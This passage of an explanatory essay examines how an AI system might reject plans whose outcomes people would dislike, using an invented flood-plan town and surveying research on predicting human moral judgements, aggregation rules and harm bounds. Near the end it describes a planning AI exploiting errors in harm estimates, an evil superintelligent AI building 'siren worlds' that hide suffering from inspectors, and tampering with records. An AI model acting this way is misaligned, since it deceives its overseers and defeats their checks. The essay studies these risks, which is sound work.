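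Letting AI systems argue over consequences, like testing facts one at a time, works best when the effects can simply be added together. Irving and colleagues are unsure whether their approach gives the right result when considerations combine in more complicated ways.

If people read the debate itself, the arguments may also change what they care about. Irving and colleagues ask whether debate could talk people out of mistaken moral sentiments, and propose testing whether longer debates reduce bias on subjects where people's unaided answers tend to be biased. That kind of test has no obvious equivalent for judgments about barns, but a town could at least measure the debate's effect by giving one group the agreed facts and another group the same facts with the debate. Suppose 35% of the first group and 55% of the second dislike plan B. The debate has raised disapproval by 20 percentage points,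 and whether the plan is rejected depends on which group's judgments the designers use. The critic may have helped people see what losing a barn means to a farmer, or it may just have written a moving speech, and the two percentages would be the same in either case.

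## How well models predict the spread of human judgements

The rejection rule depends on the share of people who would dislike an outcome, which can't be calculated from an average rating alone. Suppose people rate three outcomes on the usual scale from 1 to 5, where a 1 or 2 counts as dislike.

| Ratings | Average | Share who dislike it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives a 3 | 3 | 0% |
| Half give a 1, half give a 5 | 3 | 50% |
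| 60% give a 2, 10% a 3 and 30% a 5 | 3 | 60% |

Nobody minds the first outcome, the second divides the town evenly, and most people dislike the third. A judgement model that predicted only the average would treat all three alike.

### Two measures of error

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, use a simple measure of how far a model's answers are from people's. People say whether an act is acceptable, the researchers put the same question to the model equally often, and the error is

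Δ = |share of people who answer "acceptable" − share of the model's answers that are "acceptable"|

Suppose 32 people judge a man who won't pay for his brother's degree, and 20 of them (62.5%) find this acceptable. If the model answers "acceptable" 30 times out of 32 (93.75%), Δ is 0.3125, or about 31 percentage points. The model agrees with the majority, so a test that compared only majority verdicts would mark it correct.

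When there are more than two possible answers, researchers often use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares for each answer. Suppose 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% of people give the ratings 1 to 5, and a model predicts 0%, 20%, 60%, 20% and 0%. The distance is (10 + 0 + 20 + 0 + 10) ÷ 2 = 20 points, although both averages are 3. If ratings of 1 and 2 count as dislike, the model predicts that 20% of people dislike the outcome when 30% do. A small distance guarantees a decent prediction of d, the share who dislike the outcome, because the error in d can never be larger than the distance.

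### Moral dilemmas from Reddit

Russo and colleagues took their dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. Because language models are trained on a lot of Reddit text, the team had a language model rewrite each post and kept only the 7.2% that the model never identified as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgements, an average of 32 per dilemma.

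The team tested ten language models, along with some ways of adding variety to their answers. These included telling the model to answer as a person of a given age and gender, and collecting answers from a mixture of models.

| Method | Average Δ |
|---|---|
| Best single model (OpenAI's o1) | 0.23 |
| Worst single model (DBRX) | 0.34 |
| Invented commenters with an age and gender | 0.29 |
| Mixture of models | 0.22 |
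| Answering 50% every time | about 0.25 |

The last row isn't in the paper, but it follows from the paper's report that the dilemmas were spread almost evenly over all levels of agreement, from an even split to unanimity. The best models therefore barely beat a predictor that uses no information about the dilemma. Most of them are from 2024, and newer models may do better.

The models' error varied a lot around this average. When more than 90% of people agreed, the models' answers were close to theirs. When people were split nearly evenly, Δ rose to about 0.30 for the mixture and 0.34 for the GPT models, because even the best models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable". This is a problem for a system that rejects plans, because it could underestimate how many people would object. If half the town would dislike a plan, a model with an error of 0.34 toward "acceptable"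 would predict that only 16% would.

The models also gave a narrower set of reasons. Ten values, including autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of the values in the models' explanations, while people's ten most common values made up 35.2% of the values in theirs. Russo and colleagues tried to fix both problems by giving the model a few values to judge by for each answer. They sampled these values according to how often people had mentioned them in dilemmas on the same topic. This method cut the average Δ from 0.22 to 0.08.

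That is about as good as the test allows, since two separate groups of 32 people from the same community would differ by about 8 points on average by chance. But the team calculated how common each value was from all the human explanations in the dataset, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work on a new kind of case. For a new flood plan, nobody would have written any explanations yet, and the system would have to guess which values people would bring to it. On the most divisive dilemmas, Δ fell to about 0.05, but answering 50% every time would do equally well there, because between 40% and 60% of people call each of those acts acceptable.

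### When the details of a case change

A model can agree with people about a case and still respond differently from them when its details change. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) started with dilemmas in which somebody could do good by breaking a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They then altered each dilemma in up to three ways, by spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with family members.

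Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. Most models' answers shifted furthest when the text spelled out the benefits. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, people's answers shifted most when the victims were close to them (12.2 points), then when the suffering was vivid (10.5), and least when the text spelled out the benefits (8.3).

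How often a model agreed with people on the original dilemmas was a poor guide to whether its judgements would shift as theirs did when the dilemmas changed. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 65% of the originals, with each judgement classed as "break the rule", "keep it" or "unclear". OpenHermes, a much weaker model, agreed on only 35%, but its shifts matched people's better than GPT-4o-mini's did for two of the three changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 50%, but when strangers became family, its shifts barely correlated with people's (the rank correlation was 0.09, where 1 would mean that the dilemmas ranked in the same order by shift for the model and for people).

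The survey was small, so these correlations are rough. If equal numbers of people read each version of a dilemma, about 33 read each one, and the estimated shift for each dilemma would have a standard error of up to 12 points, which is as large as the average shift. Still, the study gives a reason not to trust a judgement model on new cases just because it did well on old ones. A model might correctly predict that 30% of people would dislike plan C, which empties the low-lying district, and then underestimate how much that share rises when the families are people's own neighbours.

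Sauter and Schirmer also found that they could raise or lower a model's sensitivity by adding a pattern to its internal activity or subtracting one. In the one small model they tried, this lowered scores on general ability tests by 1 to 3 points. To match people's sensitivity, though, developers would first have to measure it.

### The same verdict for different reasons

Such failures may arise because a model reaches the same verdicts as people in a different way. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had people and models judge 500 short moral questions. In three of the five subject areas, the people and models also picked the reasons for their judgements from a list. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority verdict on 88% to 89% of the questions. Individual people agreed with each other about as often.

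The reasons matched less well. When people could pick several reasons, the team measured overlap as the number of reasons both sides picked divided by the number that either picked. If a person picks harm and justice and a model picks harm and respect, the overlap is one third. For fairness questions, which allowed only one reason, the figures below are the share of answer pairs that matched.

| Type of question | Two people | Two leading models | A person and a model |
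|---|---|---|---|
| Is this action wrong? | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Is this excuse reasonable? (moral reasons) | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Is this treatment fair? | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

People's reasons overlapped with the models' only a little less than with each other's. The larger difference was that the leading models tended to pick the same reasons as each other, while people varied more, so asking several models won't reproduce the variety found among several people. The study provides little evidence about how well the models would predict the spread of human judgements, because only three people judged each question and the team compared the models with their majority verdict.

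Machidon and colleagues argue that models with different reasons may behave differently on new cases, but they didn't test this. Suppose the town's residents object to plan C because the council once promised never to clear the district. The model correctly predicts that they will object, but it bases the prediction on the harm of moving. If the council then offers everyone a better house, the model may predict that the objections will disappear, even though the broken promise still bothers people as much as before.

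Models are better at recognising which values are at stake. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) compared three models with nearly 700 people who had labelled the moral values expressed in tweets, news and forum posts. The models typically ranked among the top quarter of labellers. They missed 19% of the values, while people missed 53%, but they had slightly more false alarms. This ability could help a system detect that a summary touches on loyalty, but not how many people would object.

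### Asking for a percentage

Russo and colleagues asked models for their own verdicts and treated the spread of answers as a prediction of the spread of human judgements. Another approach is to ask a model directly what share of people would call an act acceptable. Even if the model's own verdict is "acceptable" every time, it may still correctly predict that many people would disagree.

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) comes close to testing how well models predict the spread of human judgements. It compares models' predictions of human behaviour with people's answers about whether to report someone. The models ranked the cases well, with a rank correlation above 0.90, but their predictions were off by an average of 22.7 percentage points.

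A model can rank plans well and still make large errors if its predictions are consistently too high or too low. Suppose 20%, 40% and 60% of people dislike three plans, and the model predicts 45%, 65% and 85%. The order is correct, but a system that rejects plans with predictions above 50% would reject the second plan, which most people don't dislike. This kind of error is fairly easy to correct if it stays the same across plans. The town could survey people about a few plans, find that the model's predictions are 25 points too high, and subtract 25 points from the others.

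The same paper's comparison of two versions of the OLMo models suggests that post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, may bias predictions of what people *would* do towards what they *should* do. If so, a judgement model built on an assistant might overestimate how many townspeople would accept higher taxes to protect farmers they have never met.

### Simulated respondents

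Many researchers have the model play individual people and then count the answers, much as a pollster would. In its basic form, the method has four steps:

1. Write a short profile of each person, such as "a 62-year-old retired nurse who rents a flat".
2. Give the model one profile and tell it to answer as that person.
3. Repeat this with profiles that match the make-up of the population.
4. Count how many simulated people gave each answer.

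*Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) combines this with asking for percentages. Its profiles come from data on people's behaviour, and each simulated person gives a full distribution of answers instead of picking one. The system then combines these distributions for each demographic group.

Reported errors can be small on ordinary survey questions. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a total variation distance of about 6 points for opinion surveys and 5 points for new questions, although the comparison figures for new questions were lower, at 3 to 4 points. For questions held out of the training data but drawn from familiar surveys, the distance was 4.5 points, only about one point better than the 5.6 obtained by using the national figure. A town with a new flood plan has no national figure to start from, so predicting how people there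 would judge the plan's outcomes would probably be harder than these results suggest.

Simulated respondents have well-known faults. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) reviews studies in which language models' answers didn't match the opinions of many demographic groups, varied less than real people's answers, and made members of a group seem more alike than they are. If every simulated farmer upstream of the wall objects to plan A, for example, the prediction misses the farmers who would gladly take the compensation and retire.

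### Learning from individual annotators

An older method learns from real people's labels without merging them into one "correct" answer. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) applied it to classifying online comments as toxic or not, a question on which people often disagree. The usual procedure was to train a classifier on the majority label. Gordon and colleagues instead trained a model to predict how each annotator would label a new comment, much as a film site predicts how each customer would rate a new film.

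Whoever uses the system then chooses a jury, for example six women and six men split evenly between four racial groups. The system repeatedly samples annotators to match that makeup, predicts each one's label, and combines the results into a verdict. It can also report the share of the jury that would call the comment toxic, say 58%, and find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse the verdict.

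A model of individual jurors predicted their ratings with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that made the same prediction for everyone. Modelling individuals even improved predictions of the combined labels, reducing the error from 0.41 to 0.27. When 18 moderators of online communities chose their own juries, 14% of the classifications changed. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the dataset would have supplied by default.

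For a flood plan, a jury is useful because it shows who objects. If 40% of the town dislikes plan B, the council would want to know whether that includes nearly every farmer. However, the system can only model people who have already labelled many similar items. Few farmers have rated even a dozen floods, whereas it is easy to collect thousands of labels for online comments.

### Simulations from two-hour interviews

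Researchers can ask people about their lives in general instead of collecting labels for one task. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each, on topics from their childhood to their views on policing. To simulate a person, they gave a language model the whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, and told it to answer as that person would.

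The participants also answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and answered them again two weeks later. The simulations correctly predicted 68.85% of the first answers, and the participants' second answers matched their first 81.25% of the time. The headline result, that the simulations were 85% as accurate as the participants themselves, is the first percentage divided by the second. Simulations based on age, gender, race and political ideology scored 71% on the same measure.

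The scores changed as the team revised the paper. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives 83% for interviews and 74% for demographics, which reduces the interviews' advantage from 14 points to 9. The latest version, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, compares more kinds of information and gives the raw accuracies in its abstract.

| Source of the prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly |
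|---|---|
| Demographic attributes | 60.4% |
| Person's answers to other surveys | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other surveys | 72.8% |
| Model also trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| Same person, two weeks apart | 79.5% |

The most accurate method was trained on other people's answers to the same questions it was predicting. A town could use it by surveying some residents about a plan and predicting how the others would answer, but it couldn't use it for thousands of plans that no one has seen. Interviews are more widely useful, and they may not need to be so long. When the team randomly deleted 80% of each transcript in the 2024 version, the score fell only from 85% to 79%.

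A model can predict individual judgements well and still get their spread wrong. Suppose each of 100 residents has a 60% chance of disliking a plan, and the model predicts the most likely answer for each one. It will predict that all 100 dislike the plan and be correct for about 60 of them, which is the best it can do without more information. A model can also predict the overall share correctly while getting many individuals wrong, because its errors can cancel out.

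Park and colleagues therefore also measured eight distortions in the overall pattern of answers, including too little variation and opinions that match ideology too closely. Simulations that combined interviews and surveys closed a median of 53.5% of the gap between demographic simulations and real people, and the trained model closed 69.3%. In both, simulated people still behaved too rationally in economic games.

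Exaggerated reactions are especially relevant to summaries. The 2024 version repeated five experiments that compare how people respond to different versions of a situation. It reports a correlation of 0.98 between the sizes of the real and simulated effects, but most of that correlation comes from one experiment with a far larger effect than the rest. In three of the others, the standardised effects were 0.40, 0.90 and 0.33 for people and 1.48, 2.98 and 2.97 for the simulations, or about three to nine times too large. This could be partly because the simulated responses vary too little, since a standardised effect is the difference between two groups divided by the variation within them. A system that tests facts one at a time might therefore greatly overestimate how much each fact changes people's minds.

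Accuracy was also uneven across groups. On the survey, accuracy differed between the best- and worst-predicted political groups by 12.35 percentage points when the simulations used demographic profiles and by 7.85 when they used interviews. That could matter in a close decision if the people living upstream are the group the model predicts worst. In *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025), a Stanford HAI summary for policymakers, the team wrote that such simulations still had some way to go before they could be used reliably.

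### From short descriptions of acts to whole outcomes

Nearly all of these data concern an opinion question, an online comment or a few sentences about what somebody did. The five-step procedure requires predictions about end states, such as a town twenty years after it built a wall. A summary of that town might contain twenty facts, some good and some bad, with no one person to blame or excuse. People may also have no settled opinion about it. Even on familiar survey questions, participants in Park and colleagues' study changed about a fifth of their answers within two weeks, and no model can predict answers more reliably than people repeat them.

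*Conditional Endorsement* has simulated adults with different skills evaluate Canada's national AI strategy, which is a little closer to judging a plan's outcome. It also describes simulations of a universal basic income and of campaigns against vaccine hesitancy. But a policy mostly states what a government will do, so someone can approve of the strategy and still dislike the country that results from it.

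The blogger dynomight wrote twelve much stranger moral puzzles, most set in the year 2825, and asked eight AI models what percentage of current Western adults would agree with a given choice. In one, an AI has three seconds to decide whether to release a virus that would make everyone 10% happier and longer-lived but obsessed with Jaffa cakes. In another, the AI could let aliens merge all human souls into a single perfect being.

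More than 1,500 readers guessed the same percentages, and the models' guesses were fairly similar to theirs, though answers varied more for the odder puzzles. Nobody surveyed Western adults, so this only compares guesses with other guesses, and readers and models could easily share mistakes. The readers also gave their own opinions, but they are an unusual group. About 12% said they would support killing a terminally ill grandmother to spend her money on saving a child.

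Even these puzzles mostly test judgements of acts, such as whether it would be right for the AI to release the virus. To test judgements of outcomes, researchers would have to ask how good or bad the resulting world is, regardless of how it came about.

Such a test wouldn't need much more data than researchers already collect. If 400 people judged each description, the measured share who dislike an outcome would have a margin of error of about 5 points. At that rate, a test with as many judgements as the Reddit dataset could cover 129 descriptions of outcomes. Researchers could then compare each result with a prediction a model made beforehand.

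## From a spread of judgements to a rejected plan

If 10% of a town is predicted to hate a plan's outcome, the rejection rule determines whether the AI should drop the plan. One sensible rule may reject a plan that another accepts.

Here are three possible rules for the usual ratings from 1 to 5. The majority rule rejects a plan if more than half the town answers 1 or 2. The minority rule rejects it if at least 5% of the town answers 1. The average rule rejects it if the average rating is below 3. All the figures about the town in this section, including the ratings below, are invented.

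| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Rules that reject it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A (higher wall) | 10% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 30% | 4.0 | minority |
| Plan B (flooded farmland) | 2% | 53% | 5% | 10% | 30% | 3.1 | majority |
| Plan C (empty the district) | 45% | 0% | 30% | 20% | 5% | 2.4 | minority, average |
| Do nothing | 15% | 45% | 25% | 10% | 5% | 2.5 | all three |

Plan A pleases 90% of people and ruins the farmers upstream. The majority rule allows it, and so does the average rule, because nine good ratings outweigh one terrible one. If the other residents' ratings stayed the same, the average would remain above 3 until 40% of the town found the plan ruinous. Most people mildly dislike Plan B, but few dislike it strongly, and only the majority rule rejects it.

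The minority rule protects the farmers but needs much better predictions. Judgement models can be off by 20 percentage points or more on divisive questions, and errors that large would make a 5% limit unreliable.

### When the outcome is uncertain

Suppose plan A has a 95% chance of an outcome that 90% of people like, because the wall holds, and a 5% chance of one that only 1% like, because it collapses. Average approval is

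0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.8555

or about 86%. If the system averages first and then applies the majority rule, the plan passes easily. If it applies the rule to each outcome first, it finds a 5% chance of near-universal dislike, which the town might refuse to risk.

The order matters because averaging hides which people would be unhappy in the same outcome. A plan certain to please 86% of the town would have the same average approval as this one, but no risk of a collapse.

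The system can also go wrong by averaging over each person's prospects. Say each of 100 farmers has a 5% chance of losing his farm, and would rate the outcome 1 if he lost it and 5 if he kept it. Each farmer's average rating is 4.8, so all of them look content. But if one flood would take every farm, there is a 5% chance that all 100 farmers are ruined. If the risks are independent, mass ruin is practically impossible, but there is a 99.4% chance that at least one farmer loses everything. A majority rule among the farmers would count against the plan only in the first case, while a rule against ruining anybody would count against it far more often in the second.

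Checking each outcome separately also takes more forecasts. If an outcome has a 1% chance of happening, a run of 100 simulations would miss it 37% of the time, and the system would need 299 simulations for a 95% chance that it appears at least once.

### How preference learning can hide a minority

Developers often have no ratings to work with, only comparisons in which a person saw two options and picked one. The usual method gives every option a single score u and assumes that people choose option a over option b with probability

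e^u(a) ÷ (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what these scores mean when people differ in ways the data don't record ("hidden context"). They proved that the method ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average.

For example, suppose 60% of the town prefers plan A to B and B to C, while the other 40% prefers B to C and C to A. Plan A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other plans, so its score is 0.6. Plan B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, so its score is the average, 0.7. The method therefore ranks B first, although most people prefer A to both B and C.

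The rule helps the minority here, but it can hurt a minority in other cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 point from seeing the information and 20% gain 10, showing it adds 1.2 points per user on average. But 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out, so the chatbot learns to do that. Borda count also gives people a reason to lie about their preferences. A resident who wants plan A might rank plan B last to lower its score.

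The team proved that no method can always recover the average value of each option from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. A farmer who slightly prefers plan B to plan A and one whom plan A would bankrupt both pick plan B, so the comparison doesn't show how strongly each prefers it.

The team's method, distributional preference learning, gives each option a spread of scores. One version describes the spread by the centre and width of a bell curve. Another assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. The spread is meant to capture disagreement and other hidden differences, so it needn't shrink as the data grow.

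The choice of version would matter for plan A. In the town, 10% of people answered 1, but a bell curve with the same average and width as the ratings puts only about 3% below 2. With a limit of 5%, even the minority rule could fail to reject the plan if it used the bell curve, despite the ruined farmers.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their method on data in which some raters had compared chatbot answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The models weren't told which was which. The researchers used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above the safe one. The cautious versions ranked answers by the score at the bottom 1% of the spread instead of the average.

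| Scoring method | Preferred the harmful answer | Matched people's choices on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Separate scores, average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Separate scores, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

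In the version with separate scores, caution about the low end cut harmful choices by more than half, and the choices were no less helpful than those made using that version's average. But the main disagreement in this test came from two sets of instructions, each covering half the data. A town's disagreements would be messier, and some of the groups that matter would be much smaller. A cut-off of 1% would also be too strict for the three flood plans, because at least 2% of people give each plan the lowest rating, so all three would get the same score.

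### Predicting individual ratings and combining them

A system that predicts each person's rating separately can combine the ratings by any rule its designers choose. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, did this with statements about British politics. Groups of four or five people each wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model drafted 16 statements that the group might agree on, a second model predicted how much each person would agree with each draft, and a formula combined the predictions into a score for the group:

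W = ((u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) ÷ n)^(1 ÷ (1−α))

u₁ to uₙ are the predicted levels of agreement of the n people, and α, like the curve in Hibbard's design, sets how much weight the least satisfied people get. W is the plain average when α is 0 and the geometric mean when α is 1. As α grows, W approaches the lowest level of agreement in the group.

Suppose nine residents would rate plan A at 0.9 and one farmer would rate it at 0.05, while all ten would rate plan B at 0.6.

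| α | Plan A | Plan B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.60 | A |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.60 | A |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.60 | B |
| no limit | 0.05 | 0.60 | B |

In the experiments, people preferred the system's statements to those of ordinary prompted language models more than 70% of the time. When a group started out divided, one of the system's statements won everyone's support in 40.8% of cases. The team secretly left some people's opinions out of the drafting, and these people agreed with the results less, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, so the statements depended on what each group had written.

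But changing α made no reliable difference to the average or the lowest agreement. Bakker and colleagues point out that even the plain average had picked statements that raised agreement among the strongest dissenters. This may not carry over to flood plans, because a wall either floods the farms or doesn't, whereas a statement can include a sentence for everybody.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a later system from the same research programme that replaced the formula with a simulated election. The system predicts how each person would rank the candidate statements, then runs a ranked-choice vote. Its voting rule prevents nearly identical statements from splitting the vote. A later essay on the system, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, gives two reasons to prefer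 rankings to scores. Adding up scores assumes that we can compare how strongly different people feel, and it encourages them to exaggerate.

People then criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it. In a separate comparison without this step, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators by 56% to 44%. The mediators had some training and a cash incentive but weren't professionals. After the full procedure, the share of groups in unanimous agreement rose from 22.8% to 38.6% in one set of experiments. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions didn't move closer together.

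Minorities made up 29% of divided groups on average, and the first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29. The weight rose to 0.36 after the criticism. People's own positions still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of the divided discussions, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

Predicted rankings are a poor basis for rejecting plans, because one plan always wins, even if everyone hates all of them. Adding "do nothing" to the ballot would help, but plan A would still win with 90% of first choices. A ranking can't show that the other 10% face ruin, so a rule that protects them has to compare how strongly people feel, which gives people a reason to exaggerate. The round of criticism may be more useful for a town. If an AI told the planner why the farmers object, the planner could revise plan A so that the town buys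 their land at a good price.

The essay adds that the predictions must be equally accurate for everyone. Language models may misinterpret people who don't write in standard English, for example, and the simulated election would then miscount their votes. The essay suggests showing people their predicted rankings so they can correct mistakes. This would work for a group of five people, but people couldn't check their rankings for thousands of rejected plans.

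### Rejecting a plan if one plausible theory predicts harm

All these methods assume the forecast is correct. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask what to do when several theories of the world fit the evidence. They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is correct, though nobody knows which. The correct member may lose a vote, but a committee that always follows the member who predicts the most harm never underestimates the danger.

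Following the most pessimistic theory would block almost every plan, so the method only considers theories that are plausible enough. A theory's plausibility is its probability given the data, which is proportional to its prior probability (its probability before the data) times how well it predicted the data. Here are three theories about the new wall.

| Theory | Plausibility | Chance of harm from plan A |
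|---|---|---|
| The ground is solid | 80% | 1% |
| The ground is soft in places | 15% | 5% |
| The wall would stand on an old river channel | 5% | 60% |

The average chance of harm, weighted by plausibility, is 4.55%, so the plan passes if the limit is 10%. Bengio and colleagues propose two rules that are more cautious. One picks the theory for which plausibility multiplied by the chance of harm is highest. Here that is the old-channel theory, at 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03. The rule then compares that theory's 60% chance of harm with the limit and rejects the plan.

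The other rule goes down the list from the most plausible theory. It keeps a theory if its plausibility is at least α times the combined plausibility of that theory and all those above it, then uses the highest chance of harm among the theories it kept. (This α is unrelated to the one in the welfare formula.) With α = 0.1, the old channel would need a plausibility of at least 10% to be kept, so it drops out. The highest remaining chance of harm is 5%, and the plan passes. With α = 0.04, the old channel stays in and the plan fails.

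The first rule is guaranteed never to underestimate harm once there is enough data, but the proof doesn't say how much is enough. The proof also assumes that every observation is an independent draw from the same unchanging process, which fits poorly for a river where people keep building houses on the banks. The second rule's guarantee doesn't require that assumption or a minimum amount of data. If the true theory had prior probability P and α is less than δ × P, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate never falls below the true chance of harm.

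This can require extreme caution. If the true theory started with a probability of one in a thousand, being 95% sure requires an α below 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005. The rule then has to account for some very far-fetched theories. Both guarantees also assume that the true theory is on the list, that somebody has defined harm, and that the system can calculate the plausibilities. Bengio and colleagues list the last two among their open problems, along with the danger that the AI proposing the plans learns to exploit errors in the estimates.

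They tested the rules in a game with ten options that pay random rewards. If a reward is too high, an explosion kills the player and ends the game. This represents a conflict between a user's profits and safety. When α was close to 0, the second rule rejected almost everything, so the player rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, it rejected little and the player often died. At values in between, it did about as well as averaging over the theories, sometimes with fewer deaths and sometimes with more. The first rule was about as cautious as the second with a low α. The experiment gives clearer evidence that the guarantee reduces earnings than that either rule works better than averaging.

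In the five-step procedure, "harm" could mean an outcome that fails the minority rule. Each theory would cover both the river and the townspeople, and a plan would fail if any plausible theory predicted too high a chance of ruining the farmers. The method could also help with the diamond behind the camera. The theories "harm has happened" and "the records show harm" fit the data equally well until somebody tampers with the records. With a low enough α, the system keeps both theories, and it can refuse to tamper if tampering counts as harm under the first theory.

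### Small minorities and universal vetoes

The minority rule stops protecting people when there are too few of them. If 40 farmers live upstream of a town of 5,000, they make up less than 1% of the combined population, and plan A passes even if it ruins all of them. The system could instead apply the rule to each affected group, and plan A would then fail because all the farmers object. But somebody would have to decide which groups count, since residents who hate the look of the wall also form a group in which everyone objects. A list of serious losses, such as a home or a livelihood, would distinguish the farmers from these residents, but it would bring back some of the written rules that the procedure was supposed to avoid.

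Giving everyone a veto avoids the choice of groups but, like the undo request, blocks nearly every plan. If each of 5,000 people independently has a one in a thousand chance of objecting, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 0.993

Even if nobody minded any of the plans, a judgement model that wrongly predicted a veto for one person in a thousand would reject 99.3% of them.

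### When no plan passes

Rejecting all three flood plans is not a safe default, because "do nothing" fails every rule in the first table. In Bengio and colleagues' game, the episode ends when the guardrail rejects every option. But if the town does nothing, 15% of people would find the result ruinous, compared with 10% under plan A.

One remedy is to ask people how the plan compares with doing nothing, and reject it only if enough of them think it is much worse. People whom the river would ruin anyway would then have no reason to block the plan. But the farmers upstream would still object, and the rule would still protect them at the expense of people in the low-lying district. Any rule that can only reject plans favours people who are comfortable with the way things are going. This is a good reason to send the council a report when the rule rejects every plan, with the predicted ratings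 for doing nothing listed beside those for the plans.

Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that no formula can remove such conflicts. He draws on proofs by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius that any complete ranking of populations of different sizes implies at least one conclusion most people find terrible, such as that a huge population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, very happy one. The plan for the new wall requires this kind of comparison if it leads to a larger but slightly less happy town.

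These proofs work by finding a cycle. Suppose one principle requires outcome X to be better than Y, a second requires Y to be better than Z, and a third requires Z to be better than X. Every ranking breaks at least one of the three. Learning from human feedback doesn't help, because people who hold all three principles will make choices that form the same cycle.

Eckersley recommends that AI systems in high-stakes settings stay uncertain about what is better, and he calculates how uncertain they have to be. If a system gives each possible ranking a probability, the chances of breaking each of the three principles must add up to at least 1, because every ranking breaks at least one. So for at least one principle, that chance must be a third or more. With k principles in the cycle, the minimum is 1/k.

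A system that only rejects plans fits this advice fairly well, because it never has to rank the plans that pass. But it still has to decide which plans to reject, and Eckersley notes that rules based on uncertain rankings will sometimes violate a principle, if only by inaction. When an AI can't tell which option is better, he suggests that it could do nothing, ask people, choose at random, look for a clearly better option or do more research, though he considers none of these ideal. For a flood plan, asking people seems the safest if there is time. A town usually has years to decide on a wall but only hours to decide on a floodgate.

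A survey of 1,000 Americans, conducted before the release of ChatGPT, gives some evidence about which procedures the public would accept. The most popular instruction for future AI systems was to think about many possible outcomes and take the action with the best result for society. Asking a wide range of people what they prefer came next, about level with doing what users would want after a very long time to think. Following the wishes of the company that made the AI came last. The most popular instruction relies on judging outcomes, but it has the AI do the judging. In related surveys, people were less willing to trust the result when the decision-makers were AIs, even smart and benevolent ones.

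Participants in those surveys also expected every method of settling moral disagreements, from democracy to expert debate, to lead to the view they already held. An upstream farmer might therefore support a majority rule at first, then oppose it when it allows a plan that floods his fields.

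## What happens when the AI searches for plans that will pass

A judgement model can be accurate on ordinary plans and still fail on the plans an AI proposes. If the AI searches many plans for ones the model predicts people will like, it will tend to find plans the model overrates. Stuart Armstrong has made this argument about whole worlds rather than single plans.

### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

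Armstrong starts by imagining an evil, superintelligent AI that can do harm only by designing future worlds and showing them to people. People can explore each world for as long as they like, and any world they approve comes about exactly as designed. The AI therefore designs a world that looks irresistible but hides enormous suffering. Armstrong calls this a **siren world**.

He expects the AI to succeed because the inspectors have only their values, some yardsticks, and whatever clever ways they can think of to find out what is really going on. A universe is far more complicated than all of these combined, so it could contain a great deal of suffering that the inspection would miss.

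The argument also works without the evil AI. If such an AI could design a siren world, then siren worlds are possible, and a search through all possible worlds for one that people would approve of could find a siren world without anybody intending it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues more generally that a search over a large and varied enough set of options is bound to include some that work like an adversary's strategy.

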